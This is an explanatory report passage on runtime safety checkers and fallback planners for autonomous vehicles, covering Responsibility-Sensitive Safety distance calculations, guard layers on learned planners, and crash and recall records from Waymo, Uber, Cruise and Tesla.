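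This design is attractive because engineers can verify the checker and the fallback, which can be much smaller programs, instead of the neural network. They also have to show that the switch always happens early enough, which is the difficult part. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop. If the checker rejects a plan 20 metres from a pedestrian, the car will hit her at about 8 metres per second, even if the fallback works perfectly and brakes at that rate. The checker therefore has to reject plans while a safe alternative still exists, well before a collision is imminent.

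### The safe following distance

The best-known set of rules for such a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should not assume that others will respect its right of way, should take care where visibility is limited, and should avoid any accident it can without causing another. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but they can't keep it out of every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

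The first rule becomes a minimum distance. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes more gently:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 a_own) − v_f²/(2 a_lead))

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which is the car under control.
- v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
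- a_acc is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- a_own is the least it will brake afterwards.
- a_lead is the hardest the car in front is assumed to brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second behind a car travelling at 10. It responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime, and then brakes at 4, while the lead car can brake at 8. The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 metres.

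If the perception system misreads the lead car's speed as 12 metres per second, the last term rises from 6.25 to 9 and the required distance falls to 30.75 metres. In the worst case, a car that kept exactly this distance would hit the lead car at about 4.7 metres per second (17 kilometres per hour). The checker would have approved the plan because it applied a correct formula to a wrong speed. If the perception system missed the lead car, the rule wouldn't require any distance.

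Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_lead. The distance must become unsafe before any collision. From that moment the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a_own or harder, and the formula leaves exactly enough room for this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following and braking with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The proof covers the rule and its model of motion, but not the sensors that supply the distances and speeds.

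The result also depends on the numbers engineers choose. If they allowed for a lead car that could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would rise to 39.75 metres, and the car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would prevent normal traffic flow, so they want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

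The calculation is quick even on a crowded street, because the checker can handle each road user separately and apply the strictest limit. The checker needs lanes as well as objects, because RSS measures distance along the lane. A car around the bend therefore counts as ahead, even if a line drawn straight forward from the bonnet would miss it.

### A safety guard for TransFuser v6

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested this kind of check on a strong learned planner. TransFuser v6 combines camera, lidar and radar data and is trained by imitation. The researchers left the network unchanged and placed a guard between its output and the car's controls. The guard uses four signals from the driving system:

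- detected objects, with their positions, classes and confidence scores
- a bird's-eye-view map that labels what is in each place
- radar returns, which give distance and speed towards or away from the car
- the planner's own intended path

Five rules turn these signals into limits on the controls.

| Rule | What it limits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | Throttle and brake | The gap is too short to stop safely |
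| Speed limit | Throttle and brake | The car exceeds the urban limit |
| Red light | Throttle and brake | The car is running out of room to stop at the line |
| Pedestrian right of way | Throttle and brake | A pedestrian is in the car's way or about to be |
| Steering stability | Steering | A turn is too sharp for the car's speed |

The obstacle rule considers only a corridor around the planned path. A rule that watched a fixed box ahead of the car would brake for vehicles parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on a bend. If the planned path goes around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. The required distance comes from a simplified RSS formula that leaves out the allowance for acceleration. With the numbers from the earlier example, it would be 29.4 metres instead of 33.5. The omission is reasonable because the guard also blocks the throttle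 when an obstacle is on the path, unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away.

For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop at the line, √(2ad), where a is the braking rate and d is the distance. At 20 metres, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 12.6 metres per second. The guard subtracts the car's actual speed from this speed and divides by a scaling constant to get a limit between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). For a car travelling at 15 metres per second and a constant of, say, 5, the limit is about −0.47.

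The guard then finds the allowed command nearest to the one the planner proposed. If the planner proposed a throttle of 0.6 with slight left steering, the guard would change the throttle to −0.47, or nearly half braking, and keep the steering the same. Engineers can trace the change to the red-light rule. When the network has low confidence about a light, the rule restricts the car less abruptly.

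The main test was Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and the same type of hazard, but in one of them the objects look different and are arranged differently from those in a planner's training. The researchers ran each route three times.

| Test | Driving score, no guard | Driving score, guard | Success rate, no guard | Success rate, guard |
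|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Bench2Drive | 94.5 | 89 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues emphasise a 15% gain in success rate with an unchanged driving score. Both figures apply only to unfamiliar scenes, and the 15% is a relative gain, equal to 10.6 percentage points. In familiar scenes and on Bench2Drive, the guard made both measures worse. For Fail2Drive, the researchers ran the guarded version themselves but took the scores without the guard from the public leaderboard, so small differences in set-up could also have affected the comparison.

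With the guard, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, which would be a drop from 19 collisions to 9 in 300 runs. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

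The driving score hardly changed in unfamiliar scenes because it penalises delays as well as collisions. The researchers argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome. That is sensible for a single encounter with a pedestrian, but a car that regularly stops in traffic creates other risks.

The guard also narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. On a combined measure of driving score and success rate, the planner alone scored 18.4% lower in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, while the guarded planner scored 9.8% lower. Part of this improvement came from the guarded planner's lower score in familiar scenes. Measured from the unguarded planner's score in familiar scenes, the guarded planner's loss would have been 12.1%.

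In two of the published examples, the guard kept the car from accelerating towards an unfamiliar object and towards a painted wall that the planner had treated as open road. In a third, the planner chose a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car but could not generate a better path, so the car waited until time ran out.

### A fallback that can steer

If the fallback is a full planner, it could find a way around the obstacle. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) pairs TransFuser++, an older model related to TransFuser v6, with a planner that searches for the path of lowest risk. The checker builds a risk map, with peaks around vehicles and pedestrians and higher values across lane lines, off the road and in junctions where the car must give way. If the highest value along the learned planner's path exceeds 0.7, the fallback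 takes over and plans on the same map.

Traffic rules change the shape of this map. For example, one rule removes the car's right of way if an ambulance is within 20 metres of the junction or likely to enter it within 10 seconds. An ordinary distance rule would treat the ambulance like any other vehicle.

The researchers tested the system in 160 simulated encounters with a car or an ambulance running a red light. TransFuser++ alone hit the other vehicle in 48 encounters, and the combined system did so in 5. But in 7 encounters, the combined system hit something at the roadside instead, such as a tree or a fence. All seven happened at the same junction, where the fallback planned a sharper turn than the car could follow. Total collisions therefore fell by 75%, less than the 89% the researchers report for collisions between vehicles.

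TransFuser v6, without a checker, had 8 collisions with the other vehicle and none at the roadside. In these scenarios, using a better learned planner prevented slightly more crashes than adding a checker and fallback to an older one. The checker also had advantages it wouldn't have on the road, because the simulator gave it the map and the true speeds and lanes of other vehicles, and the system ran slower than real time.

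### What the companies have described

Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers it essential for driving without a human at the wheel and presents it as an answer to the opacity of pure end-to-end systems. The company also says that the objects and road elements its model outputs make "powerful correctness and safety validation" possible as the car drives.

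Waymo's layer only partly resembles the classic Simplex design. The company says the layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so engineers can't verify all of it with a short proof like the one for RSS. A learned checker may detect dangers that are hard to put into a formula, but it can also make mistakes that are hard to predict. Waymo hasn't published how often the layer rejects a plan, what the car does after a rejection, or whether the layer has its own perception.

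NVIDIA runs two complete planners. *E2E自動運転サミット2026* (2026), a report by the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版, covers a September 2026 conference in Tokyo where NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun explained the design. A "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one in real time. A PwC consultant told the same conference that combining rules for safety with end-to-end AI for judging situations had become the mainstream approach. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system does the core driving while a parallel classical system adds "redundancy and safety guardrails".

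Mobileye calls its version Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary system proposes a trajectory, the guardian checks whether it is safe and feasible, and the car switches to the fallback's trajectory if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye uses this arrangement because, it argues, majority voting works only for yes-or-no questions. If a camera system outputs "brake" and a radar system outputs "don't brake", lidar can break the tie. But if three planners propose going left, right and straight on, there is no majority.

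Mobileye also considered having the car brake whenever any one of the three sensors indicates that it should. This would triple the chance of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a 2025 talk.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, checks plans as it chooses between them. One component of its software proposes many possible trajectories and another ranks them, many times per second. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the first component proposes only trajectories that a truck can physically drive, while the second enforces more complex requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. The ranking is learned mostly from expert human driving, but fixed rules cover rare events, such as a car coming the wrong way on a motorway, for which there may be no good human example.

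Bagnell also argues for explicit structure because engineers can write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful representation of a roadway. Aurora's co-founder Chris Urmson goes further. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024), he predicts that no system described as end-to-end will remain so in practice, because its developers will have to add code to correct bad habits learned from people, such as rolling through stop signs. Wayve's "safety expert sub-system" seems to fit this prediction, though Aurora has a commercial interest in making that prediction.

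### When the checker shares the planner's blind spots

A second system is useful for checking a plan mainly when it makes different errors from the first. Mobileye quantifies this benefit in a theorem about its three systems. If each fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of order ε².

The whole system fails only if at least two of its parts fail. The primary might be wrong while the guardian approves its plan, the guardian might reject a good plan while the fallback is wrong, or the primary and the fallback might both be wrong. Each pair of failures has a probability of at most ε², so the whole system fails with a probability of at most 3ε². If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the whole system fails at most 3 times in a million.

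If low sun hides a pedestrian from both the primary and the guardian in 1 out of 10,000 cases, that alone would cause 100 failures per million cases, over 30 times as many as the independent failures combined. Making each system more accurate in ordinary conditions would hardly reduce the total.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a check with this weakness. Its planner, an entry in a simulated driving challenge, chooses from 8,192 possible trajectories, and a filter penalises those that leave the drivable area or overlap a detected object. The filter gets its objects and road area from the same bird's-eye-view features that the planner uses. If the encoder fails to represent a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through the pedestrian and the filter may not penalise it.

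Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss collisions with objects that were not detected. It can also miss collisions with road users behind the car, because it covers only the front view. They also warn that the planner can run red lights, since its training labels leave out the state of traffic lights. The filter would not prevent this even if its perception were more independent or more accurate, because it checks only for collisions and road edges.

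The guard for TransFuser v6 is better protected against missed detections because its obstacle rule detects objects in two ways. One starts with the network's camera detections and adds speeds from radar. The other uses radar alone to find solid objects of any kind, so it can catch an animal or debris for which the detector has no class. Radar can produce many irrelevant echoes, but the guard ignores those outside the planned path. The radar-only check helps only with solid obstacles, because radar can't show whether a traffic light is red.

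Using different sensors throughout would give more independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using at least two independent subsystems to detect any object, partly to make testing feasible. They wanted no more than one fatality per billion hours, and demonstrating this directly would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. But if two independent systems each failed dangerously in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By their estimate, around 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough.

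I-Connect007 reported that Mobileye has built its self-driving system on this principle, with one perception system using cameras and another using radar and lidar, each able to support driving on its own. However, systems with different sensors can still fail together. Heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar, and two detectors trained with the same list of classes may both fail to recognise an unusual vehicle. Engineers need to measure how often such joint failures happen, which is much harder than measuring each system's accuracy.

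A hybrid model's own list of objects is a convenient basis for a check but not the safest one, because the list and the planner use the same encoder. A check based on the list can catch a planner that ignores a pedestrian the network has detected, as in the cyclist case from the concept-wrapper experiments, but it can't catch a planner that drives towards a pedestrian the network missed.

### The cost of false alarms

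A car that produces ten plans per second makes 36,000 an hour. If a checker rejected only one safe plan in 100,000, the car would brake for no reason about once every three hours, and a driver close behind might not stop in time.

A simple check can make driving worse. Li and colleagues gave a version of LMDrive an emergency brake that stopped the car whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. Over 16 routes in CARLA, the driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The car repeatedly stopped for false alarms and restarted until it got stuck and ran out of time. The brake didn't make the car drive more safely either, as its score for avoiding infractions fell from 0.754 to 0.658.

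Time to collision can also miss unsafe gaps. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at 15 metres per second will never collide if neither changes speed, so the two-second time-to-collision rule permits that gap. RSS would require 25.7 metres with the earlier braking figures, because the car in front might brake.

A safety layer's fixed limits can do harm even if its monitor never intervenes, and a log of interventions won't show that harm. Li and colleagues tested another monitor that was supposed to take over when the planned direction contradicted the navigation command or the car got stuck. Neither condition occurred in any of the 96 logged runs, but the software around the monitor always capped steering at 80% of the maximum and throttle at 90%. When the researchers gave LMDrive better descriptions of the hazards ahead, it steered around them more sharply, and the cap limited these manoeuvres.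 The driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7.

More detailed structure can reduce false alarms, as the corridor in the TransFuser v6 guard does for parked cars. RSS can ignore a vehicle in the next lane as long as neither car moves sideways, but this requires reliable lane estimates. A poor estimate could cause a false alarm by placing a harmless vehicle in the car's path.

### Dangers that aren't about distance

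At the junction from the first section, the old navigation route turns right although a sign forbids it. None of the guard's five rules covers turn restrictions, so a slow right turn with no one in the way would pass. A checker could reject the turn if the structured scene linked the sign to the car's lane and the checker had a rule that used this link. Many research hybrids leave out signs, so they couldn't support such a rule.

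Missing detail matters less in the case of the pedestrian looking at her phone. The guard has no field for a phone, but its pedestrian rule assumes the worst case for how fast she could approach the car's path, so the car leaves room for her to step out whether or not she has seen it. However, the car is just as cautious with a pedestrian who has made eye contact and is clearly waiting.

Some dangers have no useful worst case of this kind. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can place a soft toy on a hot stove without colliding with anything or exceeding any force limit. Similarly, a car might drive at a legal speed along an empty lane towards a burning vehicle or past a police officer signalling it to stop.

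Kim and colleagues therefore propose two layers outside the main model. The first monitors the robot's perception, plans and commands for signs of risk. The second intervenes, either by rejecting a plan so that the robot has to make a new one, or by enforcing physical limits on the final commands. They want both kinds because a physical filter can't detect that a situation is inappropriate, while a language model that judges plans may produce false statements and can't guarantee that the robot won't hit something. Their paper argues for this combination without testing it, so it doesn't show how well it would work in a car. The monitors that compare a driving model's written reasons with its path still raised many false alarms.

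Kim and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that developers should train safety into the model itself. They accept that training improves typical behaviour, but point out that nothing then stops the model's mistakes in unfamiliar situations from reaching the motors. This is the best general argument for a separate checker, and it applies equally to hybrids and pure end-to-end models.

### What can be checked without a structured scene?

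Some checks use no information about what is around the car. The guard's steering rule uses only the car's speed and dimensions. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed cuts the sharpest permitted steering to a quarter. A checker can also reject a trajectory that no car could follow or that requires braking harder than the tyres allow. These checks catch broken outputs, but they can't detect whether a smooth, feasible path would hit a pedestrian.

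A checker can also compare the plan with the navigation command, as Li and colleagues' monitor does. When the command is to turn, the path has to bend at least 20 degrees in the commanded direction as the car approaches the junction. At the junction in our example, the command is to turn right, but the correct decision is to go straight on. The monitor has no information about signs, so it would treat the legal plan as an error.

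Another approach is to measure how much the current images or embeddings differ from those in the training data, and to slow the car down if the difference is large. This needs no labels for objects or lanes, so it suits a pure end-to-end model. But the car may slow down for unusual buildings on a street that is easy to drive through, and fail to slow down for a pedestrian hidden by a parked van on a familiar street. Janssen and colleagues chose to score the planned path directly for this reason. They point out that measures of novelty or uncertainty often assume that a network always does well in some situations and badly in others, which may not be true.

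Engineers can also run several driving models and look for disagreement. If one brakes and another accelerates, at least one is probably wrong, and the car can slow down. But two models may disagree harmlessly, for example by passing a stopped van at slightly different distances. They may also agree and both be wrong. If both learned from recordings in which the car ahead always braked for pedestrians, both may fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. As with Mobileye's three systems, agreement is good evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

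A more direct solution for a pure end-to-end planner is to add the missing description of objects, lanes and lights. A team can run a separate perception system beside the planner and pass its output to the checker. NVIDIA's parallel classical system and the "safety guardian" in Autoware's roadmap are close to this arrangement. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also note that engineers can add outputs for their guard to an existing network without changing how it drives, but those outputs would again share the planner's encoder.

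The separate perception system needs its own labels, testing and computing power in the car, so the team loses some of the simplicity that is an advantage of the pure end-to-end design. The checker may also reject good plans when its perception is worse than the planner's. But it can be more independent than a checker that relies on a hybrid's built-in object list, especially if it uses different sensors and training data. A hybrid can also have a separate perception system, and engineers can then compare the two sets of objects to find out which system missed a pedestrian.

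## What have vehicles on public roads shown?

Waymo's robotaxis injure people far less often than human drivers do on similar streets. Waymo and its rivals also differ in their sensors, maps, operating areas and human supervision, so this doesn't show that a hybrid design is safer than a pure end-to-end one. Reports on individual incidents reveal more about design. In several, the car had detected the danger but its software still responded wrongly.

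### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The 95% reduction is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, a standard calculation for rare events gives a range of roughly 85% to 99%.

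The next table breaks down the crashes that injured anyone, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
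| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't separate crashes where a Waymo hit the car ahead from those where another driver hit the Waymo. If Waymo's cars often braked for false alarms, the resulting injuries would probably appear in this category, but its rate is still about half the rate for human drivers.

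Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

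The researchers also raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because about 32% of those crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't adjust the figure for serious injuries, so any under-reporting of those would make human drivers look safer than they are.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so Waymo could beat it without beating a sober, attentive person in a new car. The benchmark is matched by area, not by individual trip, although Quartz (2026) described an earlier version of the data as a comparison with people driving identical routes. According to Quartz, outside analysts pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

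Waymo's methods have passed peer review, and other researchers can check the counts against crash reports that the company must file with the government. This makes the main result fairly secure, although Waymo did most of the analysis itself. Deaths are much harder to assess, because Waymo's cars would have to drive about 110 times as far as they had by then for the company to show that they meet the fatality target Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed.

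### Why Tesla's figures don't settle the comparison

In November 2025 Tesla reported about one major collision per 5.1 million miles for its supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers overall. Tesla counted a collision as major if it set off an airbag or a similar restraint.

Waymo has one crash per 3.4 million miles if an airbag going off in any vehicle involved counts, but one per 20 million miles if only airbags in the Waymo count. Waymo looks worse than Tesla on the first measure and four times better on the second, which is probably closer to what Tesla measures. However, the two companies' cars drive under very different conditions.

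| | Waymo's robotaxis | Tesla's supervised system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Map | High-definition map made in advance | Navigation directions |
| Roads | Mapped areas, mostly city streets | Wherever owners choose to drive |
| Human driver | None | Watches and can take over |
| Crashes the company must report | Any contact that causes damage or injury | Mainly the more serious ones |

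Human supervision is the biggest obstacle to judging the software by Tesla's crash rate. If the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver corrects it, the rate doesn't change. The rate therefore measures the driver and the software together, and the software might do much worse alone.

Reporting rules can distort a comparison too. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Few human drivers would report such a collision. Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can also distort a comparison. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its fleet with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

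Tesla's driverless service avoids the problem of supervision but is much smaller. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, put the number of robotaxis covered by one complaint at about 1,000. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

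Even Waymo's record isn't a clean test of the hybrid design, because the company built up its miles over several years and many software releases, and the published totals don't break them down by release. To isolate the effect of the architecture, a company would have to run a hybrid and a purely end-to-end model with the same sensors and maps on the same roads, and publish both results.

### When the list of objects was wrong

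Two older crashes show how an explicit scene representation can mislead a planner. Both companies ran separate perception, prediction and planning software in their cars, not a hybrid model as defined here.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 19 metres per second, and could have stopped within about 46 metres by braking at 4 metres per second squared.

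The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It needed at least two positions to calculate her speed, and after each reset it had only one. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as a cyclist riding along the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's path.

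The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management.

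This crash is evidence both for and against explicit structure. Investigators could explain the software's behaviour because it had logged a class and a predicted path for the same object at each moment. But the hand-designed interface caused the fault by making an object's history depend on its label. A hybrid such as UniAD carries an object's embedding from frame to frame, which should make it less prone to this error, though it is unknown whether it would have braked in time.

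In the second case, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's recall filing and a technical review by Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise's lawyers, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it followed its rule for side impacts, which was to move out of traffic. It had also lost track of the pedestrian. A side camera still showed her lower legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

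The software's record of the scene showed no one near the wheels. Pulling over would have been reasonable if that record had been correct, but someone was there, which made the manoeuvre dangerous. A checker that relied on the same record would have approved it too. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

### What went wrong in Waymo's recalls

US companies must file a recall report when they find a safety defect, even if they can fix it with a software update. Six of Waymo's filings give some indication of which part of the system failed.

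| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | Fault, as the filing describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup under tow | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" and no hard road edge in the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates | Detection or the response to it |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Prediction and priorities |
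| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into floodwater | Response |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, priorities or both |

The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank or marked "not reported" in all six. The last column of the table comes from descriptions elsewhere in the filings.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the towing case. A truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo's software incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move, and the car hit it. A second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so several cars can make the same mistake about one unusual object.

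The car hit the pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley, and it took a combination of faults to cause the collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system gave the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The map also had no hard edge between the pole and the road, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid.

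An outside analysis, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), argues that there was no mapping error. But Waymo updated the map to meet the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that the map hadn't met them before. Both accounts could be right, since a map can correctly show that an alley has no kerb and still lack an edge that the planner relies on. Either way, a single wrong number can cause a planning error even when the scene includes the right object in the right place.

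NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with chains and gates to either how the software detected the object or how it responded. The filing covers 16 collisions, none with injuries, and doesn't identify which cause applied in any of them.

The school-bus filing gives the clearest chain of reasoning. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions.

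Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began reviewing the fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Readable intermediate results may have helped the engineers diagnose one cause correctly, but they may have missed others.

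On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It then drove in, even though the water was in its description of the scene. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

In three of the six filings (the towed pickup, the school buses and the flood), the described fault comes after detection, so a better list of objects would not have fixed it on its own. The filings also do not establish whether the faulty behaviour came from learned embeddings, explicit objects or a hand-written rule, so they can't show which part of a hybrid is weakest.

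### Waymo's problems on freeways

The construction-zone failures recurred after a fix. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to the vehicles failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

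Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

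On 20 November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that its vision-language model helps the car understand.

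None of the six earlier filings mentions the validation layer that Waymo says checks every trajectory. At least in the 2026 cases, the layer didn't keep the cars out of floodwater or closed lanes. It may have lacked a suitable rule or relied on a scene description that left out the closure.

Waymo's crash statistics don't fully cover failures like these. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Waymo's cars can therefore crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that most drivers wouldn't.

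In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its investigation may provide a fuller account than the recall filings.

### What regulators have found about Tesla

Regulators have more reports about Tesla's system, but those reports are less well explained. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Others described cars changing lanes into oncoming traffic.

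Some owners complained that FSD failed to identify traffic lights correctly, while others said that it didn't stop fully at red ones. These complaints could reflect different faults, since a passenger would see the same thing whether the network missed the light, linked it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and drove on anyway.

Engineers working on a hybrid could start by checking whether its structured scene included the red light, while Tesla's engineers would first need a probe to find out whether their network had represented the light at all. This is a real disadvantage of the pure end-to-end design, but the lack of public detail is weak evidence for it, because the investigation was at a preliminary stage and regulators rarely publish a car's internal data, whatever its design.

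NHTSA had opened a similar investigation in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million Teslas, after four crashes in poor visibility. The sensors are at least as likely as the architecture to have caused these crashes. A hybrid that used only cameras would receive the same obscured images, and a pure end-to-end model with radar might cope better.

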